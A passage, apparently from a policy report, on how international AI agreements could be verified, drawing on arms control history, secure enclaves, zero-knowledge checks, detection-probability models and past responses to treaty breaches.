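A reply after 10 milliseconds would show that the chip was within 1,500 km of the server, and replies to several servers would narrow down its location. The method fails if someone copies the secret key that the chip uses to sign its replies, because another machine could then answer in its place. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that secure versions were at least two years away.

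They expected other equipment to take about as long or longer. Adding a protected monitoring processor to existing chips would take one to three years, and introducing new chips with stronger security would take two to five, including the time to replace older ones. They were more hopeful about training software to recognise permitted jobs. Inspectors would watch a data centre run a known job, record its pattern of power use and communication, and later need to check the code only when a pattern was unfamiliar. They thought this could be ready in under two years, although nobody had tested it against a government trying to deceive it.

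These times start when serious work begins. In early 2025, Baker and colleagues found that most of the technical problems on their list were getting little or no attention. Donors gave $4.1 million in 2024 for research on one family of devices.

Krawec reaches a different ranking by asking who could act without a treaty, and compares three of 24 IAEA tools in detail. Krawec rates a public database of news, company announcements and shipping data about AI as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reports by developers rate medium, and a compulsory inventory of the hardware in each data centre rates low, because no organisation has the power to demand it. Scher and Thiergart consider much the same inventory ready to use, since they assume that governments want an agreement. The obstacle to counting chips is therefore political,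 but verifying what the chips have done is still a technical problem, and governments could start funding research on it before they agree on anything.

### Who should inspect

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties' own inspectors did the checking 95 per cent of the time. In treaties with many members, an international organisation's inspectors did it 47 per cent of the time, about ten times the rate for two-party treaties. International organisations also used cameras and other remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as the parties themselves did. All ten clauses that forbade interference with another state's satellites and sensors were in two-party treaties.

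From this they conclude that an AI treaty with many members needs its own inspectorate, which would rely mainly on continuous monitoring and send people when something looked wrong. That fits the historical pattern, but the pattern for two-party treaties comes mostly from the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia. It may reflect how those two dealt with each other more than what would suit Washington and Beijing. If the two leading AI powers made the first agreement alone, they would probably want to send their own inspectors, as the superpowers did, and could leave inspections of other countries to an international body.

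In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues asked whether governments build stronger verification for more dangerous weapons. They scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100, giving most weight to the number of verification mechanisms and how much access inspectors had. START I scored highest, at 58.7, followed by New START at 56.8 and the INF Treaty at 53.7. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than the rest, but there were large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.8, about half as much as the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. Wan and colleagues think the politics of the negotiations explains these exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does. The top three scored well because each superpower could demand as much from the other as it gave.

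The scores rate a treaty's written terms, which may not reflect how well it works. New START scored high, but nobody carried out inspections under it in its last six years. The Antarctic Treaty scored only 17.4, although it lets its leading members inspect any station at any time. Still, the finding about politics is plausible, and it gives reason to doubt that the danger of advanced AI will by itself lead to strong inspections. Wan and colleagues expect AI agreements to rely on reports and on inspections triggered by particular events, with much less access to the models and their training data.

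An AI inspectorate would also have trouble hiring. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspectors could count chips and check seals without such engineers, but they would probably need them to judge whether a training run matches its declaration.

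They also want unusual readings to trigger inspections automatically. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of another member's territory at short notice, but none has ever done so, partly because a demand amounts to a public accusation. With an automatic rule, governments would not have to make that demand. But inspectors would also be sent to many data centres that had done nothing wrong, since power use can change for ordinary reasons. The parties would have to agree beforehand on how unusual a reading must be to trigger an inspection.

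## Inspecting without exposing secrets

An inspector checking that a data centre has kept to a limit will probably learn other things too, such as how quickly its owner could expand or how a company trains its best models. Governments have turned down agreements they otherwise wanted because of what inspectors might see. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main reason rivals so seldom limit their weapons.

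### Too little access or too much

States spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016. Rivals could in principle negotiate the same balance of power and save much of that money, but they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state could remove its rival's fear by letting inspectors go anywhere.

Their model has two states. One might arm, and the other can offer it a deal or respond with something costly, such as a war or an arms build-up of its own. The first state decides whether to admit monitors and whether to start a secret programme. If the programme succeeds, the balance of power shifts in its favour. If the monitors find it first, the deal ends. Leaving out the model's discount on future gains, cheating does not pay when

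[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds before the rival can react, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes one that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the largest reward the deal can offer for compliance, which a cheater loses. *G* is how much better off the state would be with the weapon than if it were caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of the programme.

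Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 50, *k* is 1 and λ is 10 per cent. Monitoring then has to catch at least a third of secret programmes. If λ rises to 15 per cent because the state has become better at the technology, monitoring has to catch about 59 per cent.

Monitoring also has an upper limit. If the inspecting state learns too much, it would rather attack, or build weapons to exploit the weaknesses it has seen, than keep the deal. Suppose this happens once inspections would catch half of all secret programmes. With the first set of numbers, the two states can agree on any level of inspection that catches between a third and a half of these programmes, but with the second set no level satisfies both states, and they go on arming.

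Rivals can agree without inspectors when satellites and spies are enough to reach the lower limit, as they did in SALT I. The model also implies that rivals could always reach a deal if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying. However tempting it was to cheat, they could add inspectors until cheating became hopeless. A device that limited what inspections revealed in this way would therefore be very valuable.

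The difficulty of inspecting without exposing secrets depends partly on what else is at the site. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing bomb material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Inspectors could check the first at a few large plants, but for the second they would have to visit many military bases, because the work is small, quick and easy to pass off as ordinary explosives testing. The secrets can also be commercial. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for fear of losing trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

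### Palaces, empty cupboards and missile plants

Iraq is the most striking of Coe and Vaynman's cases. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, and American officials mostly assumed that Saddam Hussein was hiding weapons. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors had to see them, but he also lived in them. The security service that had concealed the weapons programmes also protected him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

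Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, since a ship that takes years to build in an open dockyard is hard to hide. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspections, which Britain refused. The Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low British stocks of war material had fallen. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. But France would not accept limits without inspections.

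In the first round of the INF negotiations, from 1980 to 1983, the United States asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into American factories. The second round succeeded after they settled for much narrower access and a sensor at one missile plant that would show only whether a departing missile was of the banned type. They knew that this would miss some violations.

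The INF case also shows a weakness in the theory. The Soviet Union's missiles and factories were much the same in 1987 as in 1983, but its leaders had decided that the military's objections to inspectors protected waste and incompetence more than Soviet strength. If the danger of inspection depends on what leaders believe about it, the theory can explain almost any outcome after the fact. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) gives domestic politics a larger role and argues that changes such as a new leader can make agreements possible. Iraq is better evidence for the original theory, because Saddam had no weapons left to protect and still kept inspectors out, despite the enormous harm this brought him.

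### Hiding everything but the answer

The simplest remedy is managed access, in which the inspected state covers or removes whatever is sensitive before letting inspectors in. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host cover equipment, put papers away, log off computers and limit inspectors to a random sample of rooms, which the inspectors choose. The IAEA's Additional Protocol allows similar arrangements, as long as inspectors can still do their job. New START inspectors counted warheads that were hidden under covers.

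Covers don't help when an inspector has to confirm that an object is a warhead. A detailed measurement of its radiation would show whether it is one, but would also reveal something about its design. The NPT forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others build nuclear weapons, so inspectors from countries without them must not see such a measurement.

An information barrier keeps secret measurements from the inspector by putting a computer between the inspector and the detector. The detector measures the object inside a sealed system, the computer compares the result with an agreed standard, and the inspector sees only a green or a red light. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such a system for plutonium from dismantled weapons. It would have checked whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether there was more than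 an agreed amount. In August 2000 American scientists demonstrated a similar system to Russian officials at Los Alamos on a real weapon component. The governments never put either system into routine use.

A state could pass that check with a lump of plutonium that had never been in a bomb. Template matching is stricter, because the computer compares each object with a stored measurement of a genuine warhead. But the inspectors need to know that the warhead used for that measurement was genuine, perhaps by picking it themselves from a deployed missile. Somebody also has to guard the stored measurement, which is secret.

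Both methods also depend on electronics that each side has reason to distrust. The host worries that the box will leak the measurement, and the inspector worries that it will show green whatever is inside. Britain and Norway began working together on this problem in 2007. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles, with Norway playing a nuclear-armed state that was dismantling a bomb and Britain sending the inspectors. Radioactive cobalt stood in for the bomb material, and the inspectors followed it through dismantlement with seals, cameras and a prototype information barrier. A second exercise in 2010 concentrated on managed access. The work showed that a country without nuclear weapons can help to design the checks without learning how to make a bomb. But measuring cobalt reveals nothing secret, so nobody had a strong reason to attack the equipment. A larger group, the International Partnership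 for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, has since developed more tools and tested them in notional exercises, according to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025).

### Zero-knowledge warhead checks

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it. Computer scientists invented the idea for calculations, and physicists later found a way to apply it to physical objects so that no computer holds the secret measurement.

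*ZKPs* (2020) describes a version with photographic film. The host wants to prove that a second object is identical to a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. It exposes two films with the negative of the genuine warhead's radiation image and seals them in boxes. The inspector decides which film goes behind which object. Radiation passing through each object then adds a positive image to the film. If this matches the negative, the film comes out a uniform grey that contains no information about the design.

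A host with a fake could prepare one film to match it and hope that the inspector puts that film in the right place. This works half the time. If they repeat the procedure five times with fresh films, the chance that the cheating goes undetected falls to 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports an experiment using neutrons and detectors in which tiny droplets turn into bubbles when a neutron hits them. The method could show whether two objects were identical without recording their shape or composition, and the detectors had no electronics to tamper with. The experiment compared arrangements of metal blocks, not warheads. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) simulated a second method, which uses slower neutrons and is sensitive to the bomb material itself.

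*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* points out that these methods often need specialised hardware and measure an object only once. They protect the host's secrets only if the host is honest and careful. If the objects differ, or someone places one slightly crooked, the films show a faint image of the difference.

| Method | What the inspector sees | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Managed access | A site with its sensitive parts covered or removed | In treaties: Chemical Weapons Convention, Additional Protocol |
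| Simple neutron counts | Roughly how many neutrons an object gives off, and where | In treaties: INF, START I, New START |
| Information barrier | A green or red light | Demonstrations and exercises |
| Template matching | Match or no match with a stored measurement | Laboratory systems |
| Zero-knowledge comparison | A blank image if the objects match | Experiments on stand-ins, and simulations |

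The neutron counts worked because they were crude. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that inspectors used them under the INF Treaty to tell banned SS-20 missiles from permitted SS-25s, which looked the same from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so a rough pattern of neutrons was enough. The more sophisticated methods remain unproven against a determined cheat, and no treaty has yet required them, largely because none has counted warheads in storage or followed them through dismantlement.

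### Running a test that neither side can see

The closest AI equivalent of an information barrier is a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that encrypts everything it works on, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how outsiders can trust one. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign a hash of the software it is running. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, and nobody can work backward from the code to the file. Both parties can therefore inspect a program, compute its hash themselves, and check that the enclave is running exactly that program before sending in their secrets.

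In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined tried this with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the procedure. Each organisation kept its asset on its own server and published a fake version, so that a researcher could write a test without seeing the real thing. Both organisations reviewed and signed the code. The enclave then received the model and the test data over encrypted links, ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. The enclave took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

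Neither asset was secret. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI published in 2019, and the data were five rows from a public set of biology questions. OpenMined acknowledges in a later account, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, that the 2024 trial did not achieve the main goal of protecting two organisations' real secrets. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, overstates what the trial showed by describing it as one in which each party had data it did not want to reveal, and by writing that the approach "could be applied at scale today".

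A second trial did so in 2026. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts that no model had processed before, on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. Google could not see the prompts or the answers, and the testers could not see the model's weights. Each side could also hide parts of its code if those parts used only approved basic operations that cannot send data out of the enclave.

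Trask, Messing and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the trial. Some of Google's code was too hard to rewrite in approved operations, so AVERI accepted it without a full inspection. Google's own services also signed and checked the enclave's report. The researchers published no scores, so the trial is evidence that the procedure works but tells readers nothing about the model. It ran on a single chip, while the largest models need many connected chips, and the traffic between them could leak information.

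These trials went well partly because everyone wanted them to. An enclave is safe as long as the chip's manufacturer and the computer's owner do not conspire against the user. AVERI could reasonably assume they would not, but the Chinese government could hardly assume that of Nvidia and Google in a treaty with the United States. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says enclaves need more research before regulators could rely on them to check what AI chips are doing, and describes Nvidia's as the most relevant because it is on the AI chip itself. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that a signed hash proves which program ran but does not prove that the program protected the right information. The timing and power use of jobs can also reveal a laboratory's research strategy, even when the data are perfectly sealed.

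### Checking training records in private

Testing a finished model does not show how its developer trained it. To check the training, Harack proposes combining hashes with a neutral data centre that both governments guard. During training, the developer's hardware would produce hashes of the data and calculations. These would reveal nothing about the original files but would expose any later change to them. The developer would later bring the files to the neutral centre, where computers would check them against the hashes, test whether the training complied with the rules, and release only the verdict. The inspecting side could also keep its tests secret, since a developer that knew them in advance could train a model to pass.

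Several groups are working on parts of this design. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, want to tap every cable that carries data in or out of a data centre and hash all the traffic. An inspector could later demand the data behind any hash. The taps split the light in optical fibres, so neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

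Repeated calculations can differ by small amounts, which makes them hard to compare and could let a cheat hide stolen information in what looks like rounding error. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that these differences disappear once an inspector knows a short list of settings. In its tests, predictions of a model's outputs were exact on four types of Nvidia chip. The result applies to running a trained model, but a long training run spread over thousands of chips would be harder to reproduce.

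A true zero-knowledge proof would need no neutral building. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a scheme in which a developer commits to a set of weights and proves, without showing them, that they achieve a stated result on public text. The auditor can check the proof on far less powerful computers than the developer's. But a proof about one model does not rule out others that the developer has not mentioned, and producing such proofs for the largest models still takes a great deal of computation.

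*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) comes closest to measuring Coe and Vaynman's trade-off for AI. It examines how much secret work a data centre could hide from an inspector who reads its power meter. If the inspector's only other information is the numerical precision of the declared work, the limit on what could be hidden is loose. The limit tightens as the inspector learns more, for example by rerunning the declared work on their own hardware. Each reduction in doubt requires the developer to disclose more about what it was doing.

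### Daley's feedback loop

Daley argues that these problems make one another worse. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see. The restrictions leave doubt about whether it is complying, and officials and politicians on the other side use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the original fear. Better analysis can extract more evidence of compliance from the same data, but it also extracts more secrets. A series of harmless-looking reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing is. The inspected state also has to consider what future AI systems might infer from data that its rival has stored.

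Arithmetic supports his worry about repeated reports. One yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but if 100 data centres each give one answer a day, the inspecting state has 36,500 answers after a year. If it may also choose the questions, it can repeatedly ask whether a training run was above or below the middle of the remaining range of possible sizes. Ten such questions narrow the size to about a thousandth of the original range.

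Daley proposes a requirement he calls filterability. It should be technically possible to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they see would not be enough. He wants engineers to test how much each device leaks when someone queries it repeatedly or combines its output with other sources. He cites recent work that measured and reduced such leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but adds that this does not show the same could be done across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

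The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues takes nearly the opposite approach. Its technical body would have to pass everything it received or produced, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. Each government could then judge compliance for itself, as the superpowers did, without having to trust an international official's verdict. But each would in effect be sending its declarations and monitoring data to the other's intelligence analysts. By Coe and Vaynman's argument, that would give both governments good reason to declare as little as possible.

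Daley's loop is a real danger, but it can be stopped. In the INF talks, the United States reversed it by asking for less access and accepting that it would miss some violations, and it got a treaty. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this can work because inspections need only be good enough to make cheating not worth the risk. The agreement Daley has in mind would also demand less than a ban, because the two governments would warn each other of large training runs without capping them. An undetected violation would therefore do less harm, and inspectors could tolerate more doubt.

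### Are secrets safer with software than with inspectors?

Harack is more hopeful than Daley because he thinks a program can inspect better than a person. Human inspectors remember what they see in a weapons plant and may report it, but a program can delete everything except the answer, and both sides can read all of its code beforehand. AI training is also easier to verify than warheads in a way he does not stress, because a digital record can be hashed, copied and rerun exactly, while two measurements of the same warhead always differ a little.

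But the program has to run on a chip that someone could have sabotaged, and designers of information barriers had the same problem. In 2019, the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built an information barrier around a 1970s processor, which was simple enough to examine and too old for anyone to have sabotaged it with a future treaty in mind. Nobody could check a modern AI model on such a processor, though. Harack thinks it might be foolhardy to trust today's enclaves to withstand the United States or China, so he wants the neutral data centre. That centre would still need advanced chips, and for now one side or its allies would have designed nearly all of them.

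A failure to protect secrets would also do more damage in AI. A leaky information barrier might reveal part of a warhead's design, but the thief would still have to find the plutonium and build the weapon. Someone who got hold of a model's leaked weights would already have the finished model.

Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors measure physical quantities that experts on both sides can check against objective standards, whereas AI has no comparable test of whether a system will turn out to be harmful. Even a perfectly private check is of little use if the parties cannot agree on what it should measure. This is a serious objection to treaties about what models can do, but a much weaker one to a limit on training compute, where a private check would only have to count arithmetic operations.

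Harack seems right that software could eventually reveal less than a human inspector, and Daley seems right that nobody has shown it can do so against a hostile government. The two governments could test this on models that are a few years old. Each could give the other's engineers an enclave containing such a model and invite them to try to steal the weights, since a successful theft would do little harm.

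## Deciding how much certainty is enough and how to answer a breach

Inspections that protect secrets leave some doubt about whether a state is complying, so governments have to decide how much doubt they can accept and how to respond to a violation. Arms control negotiators have argued over both questions since the test ban talks of the early 1960s.

### Seven inspections or three

The 1963 treaty left out underground tests because the United States demanded seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered only three. The gap had been much wider in August 1960, when the Americans suggested 20 and the Soviets three, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. In November 1961 Moscow refused to allow any, saying that the West only wanted to send in spies.

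Arthur Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, explained that the American delegation he had led wanted one inspection for every five tremors that distant instruments could not identify. Soviet scientists expected no more than 60 such tremors a year on their territory, which meant 12 inspections. American scientists expected more, which could have meant up to 20 inspections. Better instruments then allowed Washington to lower its demand to eight or ten, and later to seven. Dean also told the Soviet deputy foreign minister that three inspections would really amount to one, because the United States could never risk using its last.

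In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy agreeing to two to four inspections, thinking he was accepting an American offer. Soviet officials said Dean had proposed that figure. Dean denied it, and the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that Dean and his Soviet counterpart had talked without an interpreter. Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections in July 1963.

It is hard to say which number was right. Suppose that instruments record 60 unidentified tremors in a year and inspectors choose among them at random. If one tremor is a secret test, seven inspections have a 12 per cent chance of finding it and three have a 5 per cent chance. If ten are secret tests, the chances of finding at least one rise to 74 per cent with seven inspections and 43 per cent with three. A government that fears a single test would reject either number of inspections, while one that worries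 only about a long series might accept either.

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher, in *The Politics of Verification*, studied test ban talks from Eisenhower to Clinton. As Daley summarises her work, technical evidence limits what anyone can reasonably claim, but within those limits politicians decide how much risk to tolerate, so "adequate" verification is a political settlement. For example, a state might hide a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavern, which makes the seismic signal much weaker. Opponents of a ban assumed that this would be easy, while supporters pointed out how hard it would be to dig the cavern and contain the explosion without anyone noticing.

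Politics can also influence whether a government calls something a violation. *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister 2005) describes a 1987 dispute over whether the Soviet Union had broken the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. Three American agencies thought it probably had, and three did not. Reagan sided with the accusers, and his successor dropped the charge in 1990. Hafemeister, who was the State Department's technical lead on testing, believes officials wanted to ease the pressure on Washington to join Gorbachev in a complete test ban. He is not neutral, since his department had opposed the charge, but the measurements at Semipalatinsk supported his side.

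### What "effective" verification means

The Reagan administration said it wanted "effective" verification. Paul Nitze, its arms control adviser, told senators during the INF Treaty hearings that this meant the United States should be able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that the United States should also be able to detect patterns of small violations that posed no immediate danger.

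This standard tolerates cheating that makes no military difference. The news report *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* quotes Nitze admitting that no system could rule out a few missiles hidden somewhere in the Soviet Union. But the Soviet Union could keep a significant hidden force only at great cost and risk, and its commanders would trust the missiles less each year because they could not flight-test them. A secretly trained AI model does not have this weakness, because its weights do not decay and its owner can test it in private.

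The amount of cheating that matters depends on the limit. Christopher Ford, a former American verification official, points out in *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* (2011) that when each superpower had 30,000 warheads, inspectors could miss many of them without upsetting the balance. In a world with no nuclear weapons, a handful could be decisive. Similarly, one hidden training run would matter little under the notification agreement Daley has in mind but could defeat the purpose of a ban on superintelligence.

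### How likely detection has to be

A short calculation gives the detection rate needed to deter a state. Let *p* be the chance that its rival detects a breach and punishes it in time. Let *G* be what the state gains if it gets away with the breach, and *L* what it loses if it does not, both compared with keeping the agreement. Cheating pays when

(1 − *p*)*G* > *pL*,

so deterrence requires

*p* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

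If a state would gain as much from cheating undetected as it would lose from being caught, detection has to work more than half the time to deter it. If the gain is nine times the loss, detection has to work more than 90 per cent of the time.

A government that believes an AI lead could be decisive will expect a very large gain from a secret training run. Suppose such a run is normally worth 1, but is worth 1,000 if it gives its owner a permanent advantage. The table shows how reliable detection has to be to deter one when the penalty is small and when it is large.

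| Chance that the run gives a decisive lead | Expected gain | Detection needed if the penalty is 10 | Detection needed if the penalty is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 9% | 1% |
| 1% | 11 | 52% | 10% |
| 10% | 101 | 91% | 50% |
| 50% | 501 | 98% | 83% |

When the penalty for a breach is small, the required certainty rises above 90 per cent even if the government sees only a one-in-ten chance of a decisive lead.

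The table treats the penalty as fixed, but it may grow with the prize. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause in AI development between two countries in which the only punishment for cheating is that the other side starts racing again. With Gan's invented values, complying is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful breakout 3.2 and an open race 1.0. A country that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught, so detection has to work about 32 per cent of the time to deter cheating. If sole control of advanced AI becomes ten times as valuable, the required detection rate rises to 66 per cent, but it never passes 70 per cent however large the prize. The rate levels off because the race carries a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe in the model, compared with 10 per cent under the pause, so a country that triggers a race endangers its own share of the prize.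 This result depends on the generous assumption that the agreement leaves each country with half the prize.

Deterring an attempt is also different from stopping one. At Gan's threshold of 32 per cent, a government that cheats anyway succeeds 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that to 10 per cent would take about six times as much monitoring, and in Gan's example neither country would pay for even twice as much. Governments might accept a system that only deters if the danger is a lost advantage, but if it is a superintelligence that nobody controls, they would want the system to also stop reckless states that are not deterred.

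Both calculations also leave out the fear that the other side is cheating. Mauricio Baker argues that weak verification tempts states to cheat first because they expect their rivals to do so. Better inspections are one remedy. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests another, which is to design agreements so that the first state to leave gains only a small lead, lowering *G* in the formula.

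### Iklé's question

In the formula, *p* covers only the breaches that somebody punishes. If inspectors detect 90 per cent of violations but governments respond effectively to only half of those, a cheat succeeds 55 per cent of the time. Fred Iklé's RAND study *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) examined what would happen after a violation came to light. In January 1961 he published an article in *Foreign Affairs* called "After Detection—What?"

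Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. He also thought the injured country might have other policies it did not want to put at risk by responding. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Brad Roberts, 2001) explains Iklé's distinction between two kinds of military response. A restorative response puts the injured country back where it would have been without the agreement, for instance by resuming its own tests. Iklé thought this a poor deterrent, since the cheat might expect to end up no worse off: "heads you lose, tails we're even". If *L* is zero, detection would have to be certain to deter cheating. A punitive response leaves the cheat worse off, but the injured country has to pay for a larger military build-up and risk a faster arms race.

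The two countries Gan describes deter each other with a restorative response alone because both prefer the agreement to the race. Iklé worried about a state that did not mind returning to the race. For an AI agreement, it therefore matters a great deal whether each government really fears an uncontrolled race or has signed mainly to slow the other down.

### Quiet commissions and the Russian missile

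The superpowers dealt with most complaints in private. The INF Treaty set up a Special Verification Commission for this purpose, and Hafemeister lists some of the disputes it and the two governments had to settle. Soviet crews had moved missiles on their launchers nearly 200 times in a way the treaty did not allow, and they changed the practice after the commission discussed it. For ten days in March 1990, the Soviets refused to let American inspectors X-ray missiles leaving the Votkinsk plant, until the Americans changed their procedures. Hafemeister judges that none of these violations was militarily significant and that most came from sloppiness.

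The commissions did worse with deliberate violations. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* used the case to argue that detecting a violation does not correct it. In *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty*, the foundation asked for penalties to be written into the treaty. The Senate approved the treaty without them in 1988. The Soviet Union still destroyed every missile it had declared, so written penalties were evidently unnecessary while Moscow wanted the treaty.

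That changed under Vladimir Putin. From 2013, American officials complained that Russia had developed a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, which Russia repeatedly denied. The United States called a meeting of the Special Verification Commission in October 2016, named the missile publicly in late 2017 and gave further details a year later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. By then Russia had deployed several battalions of the missile. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. Russia kept its missiles, but the United States was now free to build similar ones, which made its withdrawal a restorative response in Iklé's sense.

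*The INF Treaty* (2019) attributes the treaty's collapse partly to its rigidity. The treaty banned a whole class of missiles worldwide, which Russia increasingly resented, and had no flexible way to review its terms. A more flexible treaty might have survived, though perhaps only by allowing the disputed missile.

### North Korea and Iran

When a state breaks the rules against spreading nuclear weapons, the IAEA can only report it. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto this (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Roberts adds that many governments have little reason to help. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's. A superintelligence that escaped control would threaten every country, so it might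 be easier to form a coalition against a state that risked building one, if other governments believed in the danger.

In 1993, after the IAEA demanded to see two suspicious sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. Under a 1994 deal, it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, gave sanctions some of the credit. Ford writes that Washington knowingly overlooked one or two bombs that its intelligence agencies thought North Korea already had, to stop it from making many more. That was a reasonable trade, but it shows how a government's wish for a deal can affect what it counts as a serious violation.

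In 2002 American intelligence concluded that North Korea was secretly enriching uranium. The fuel deliveries stopped, North Korea left the NPT in January 2003, and it tested a bomb in October 2006. According to Ford, American diplomats who wanted a new deal then began to play down the evidence about uranium. In 2008 they were willing to accept a letter in which North Korea only acknowledged American concerns. Ford had worked for the State Department bureau that lost this argument, but his view of the evidence gained support in November 2010, when North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a working enrichment plant.

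An exile group exposed secret nuclear sites in Iran in 2002, and the Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006. In 2015 Iran accepted limits and close inspection in exchange for relief from sanctions. IAEA reports confirmed that it was complying, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran then gradually abandoned the limits. Deterrence depends on how much worse a state fares when it cheats than when it complies. If a state expects to be punished either way, *L* falls toward zero and even excellent inspections will not deter it.

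In June 2025, one day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined in nine days later. The strikes badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants and set its programme back, but they also left inspectors knowing less about it. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors lost track of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is more than ten significant quantities.

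All these responses were slow by the standards of AI.

| Case | Warning | Response | Delay | What the accused state had by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | 1983 | Soviet admission, 1989 | 6 years | An unfinished radar |
| Iran | August 2002 | UN sanctions, December 2006 | 4 years 4 months | A pilot enrichment plant |
| North Korea | Left the NPT, January 2003 | UN sanctions over its nuclear test, October 2006 | 3 years 9 months | A tested bomb |
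| Russian 9M729 missile | 2013 | US withdrawal from the treaty, August 2019 | 6 years | Several battalions of missiles |

### Inspections that nobody requests

Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are faster. Inspectors can arrive on 12 hours' notice, and the accused state cannot refuse them. The convention's executive council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours of the request.

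No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever demanded a challenge inspection, partly because a public accusation is awkward. The accuser may also have to reveal how it learned about the site. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and a guilty state can claim that it has been cleared. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states do not ask for these inspections when a great power protects the violator. Russia protected Syria after Syrian forces used chemical weapons. Other governments relied on fact-finding missions instead, and members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021, more than seven years after it joined.

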